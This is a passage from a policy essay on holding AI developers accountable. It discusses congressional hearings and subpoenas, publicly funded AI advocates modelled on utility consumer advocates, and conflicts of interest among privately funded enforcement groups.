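Congress can demand information that a company or agency refuses to give the public. Charalambe Boutris, the inspector who had tried to ground Southwest's aircraft, and a colleague took their concerns to a House committee and testified in April 2008. The Federal Aviation Administration had proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million the month before, while the committee was investigating. In 2012 Congress required inspectors who leave the agency to wait two years before dealing with it on behalf of an airline they had overseen. Congress also created an office to investigate aviation safety complaints from whistleblowers.

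Hearings work best when legislators can compel answers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman in October 2026, asking him to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and continue its pause on models until independent oversight existed. Altman could ignore the letter without breaking the law. When Democrats take control of the House in January, its committees could subpoena the records of the leak investigation and question both sides under oath. They could hear evidence about model designs in private, although members who receive money from the industry might not press hard.

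### Publicly funded advocates

Many American states pay a consumer advocate to argue against electricity companies' requests to raise prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators tended to allow the companies lower profits where such an advocate took part. The states that created advocates may have differed in other ways, but the result fits Ayres and Braithwaite's argument that a regulator behaves differently when it hears from others besides the company.

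An AI advocate could read confidential incident reports, question the enforcer's decisions and publish its objections. An office of ten staff, at an average of $250,000 each, would cost $2.5 million a year, which is little compared with the cost of testing models. But politicians could cut that budget if the advocate embarrassed them, so the office would need some of the same protections as the enforcer.

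Private groups don't depend on politicians, but their funders have interests of their own. Dustin Moskovitz, whose philanthropy has funded much of the work on AI safety, was an early investor in Anthropic. If a group funded by Anthropic could prosecute OpenAI, a court would have to consider whether the group was protecting the public or helping a competitor. The same problem would arise if OpenAI's investors funded a group that sued Anthropic.

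A developer can also use questions about funding to intimidate its critics. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, partly to find out whether Elon Musk was funding them. The Midas Project denied receiving money from Musk. The law could require every group with enforcement rights to publish its large donations, and deny those rights to groups funded by developers or their major investors. A company would then have less reason to demand a critic's private records.
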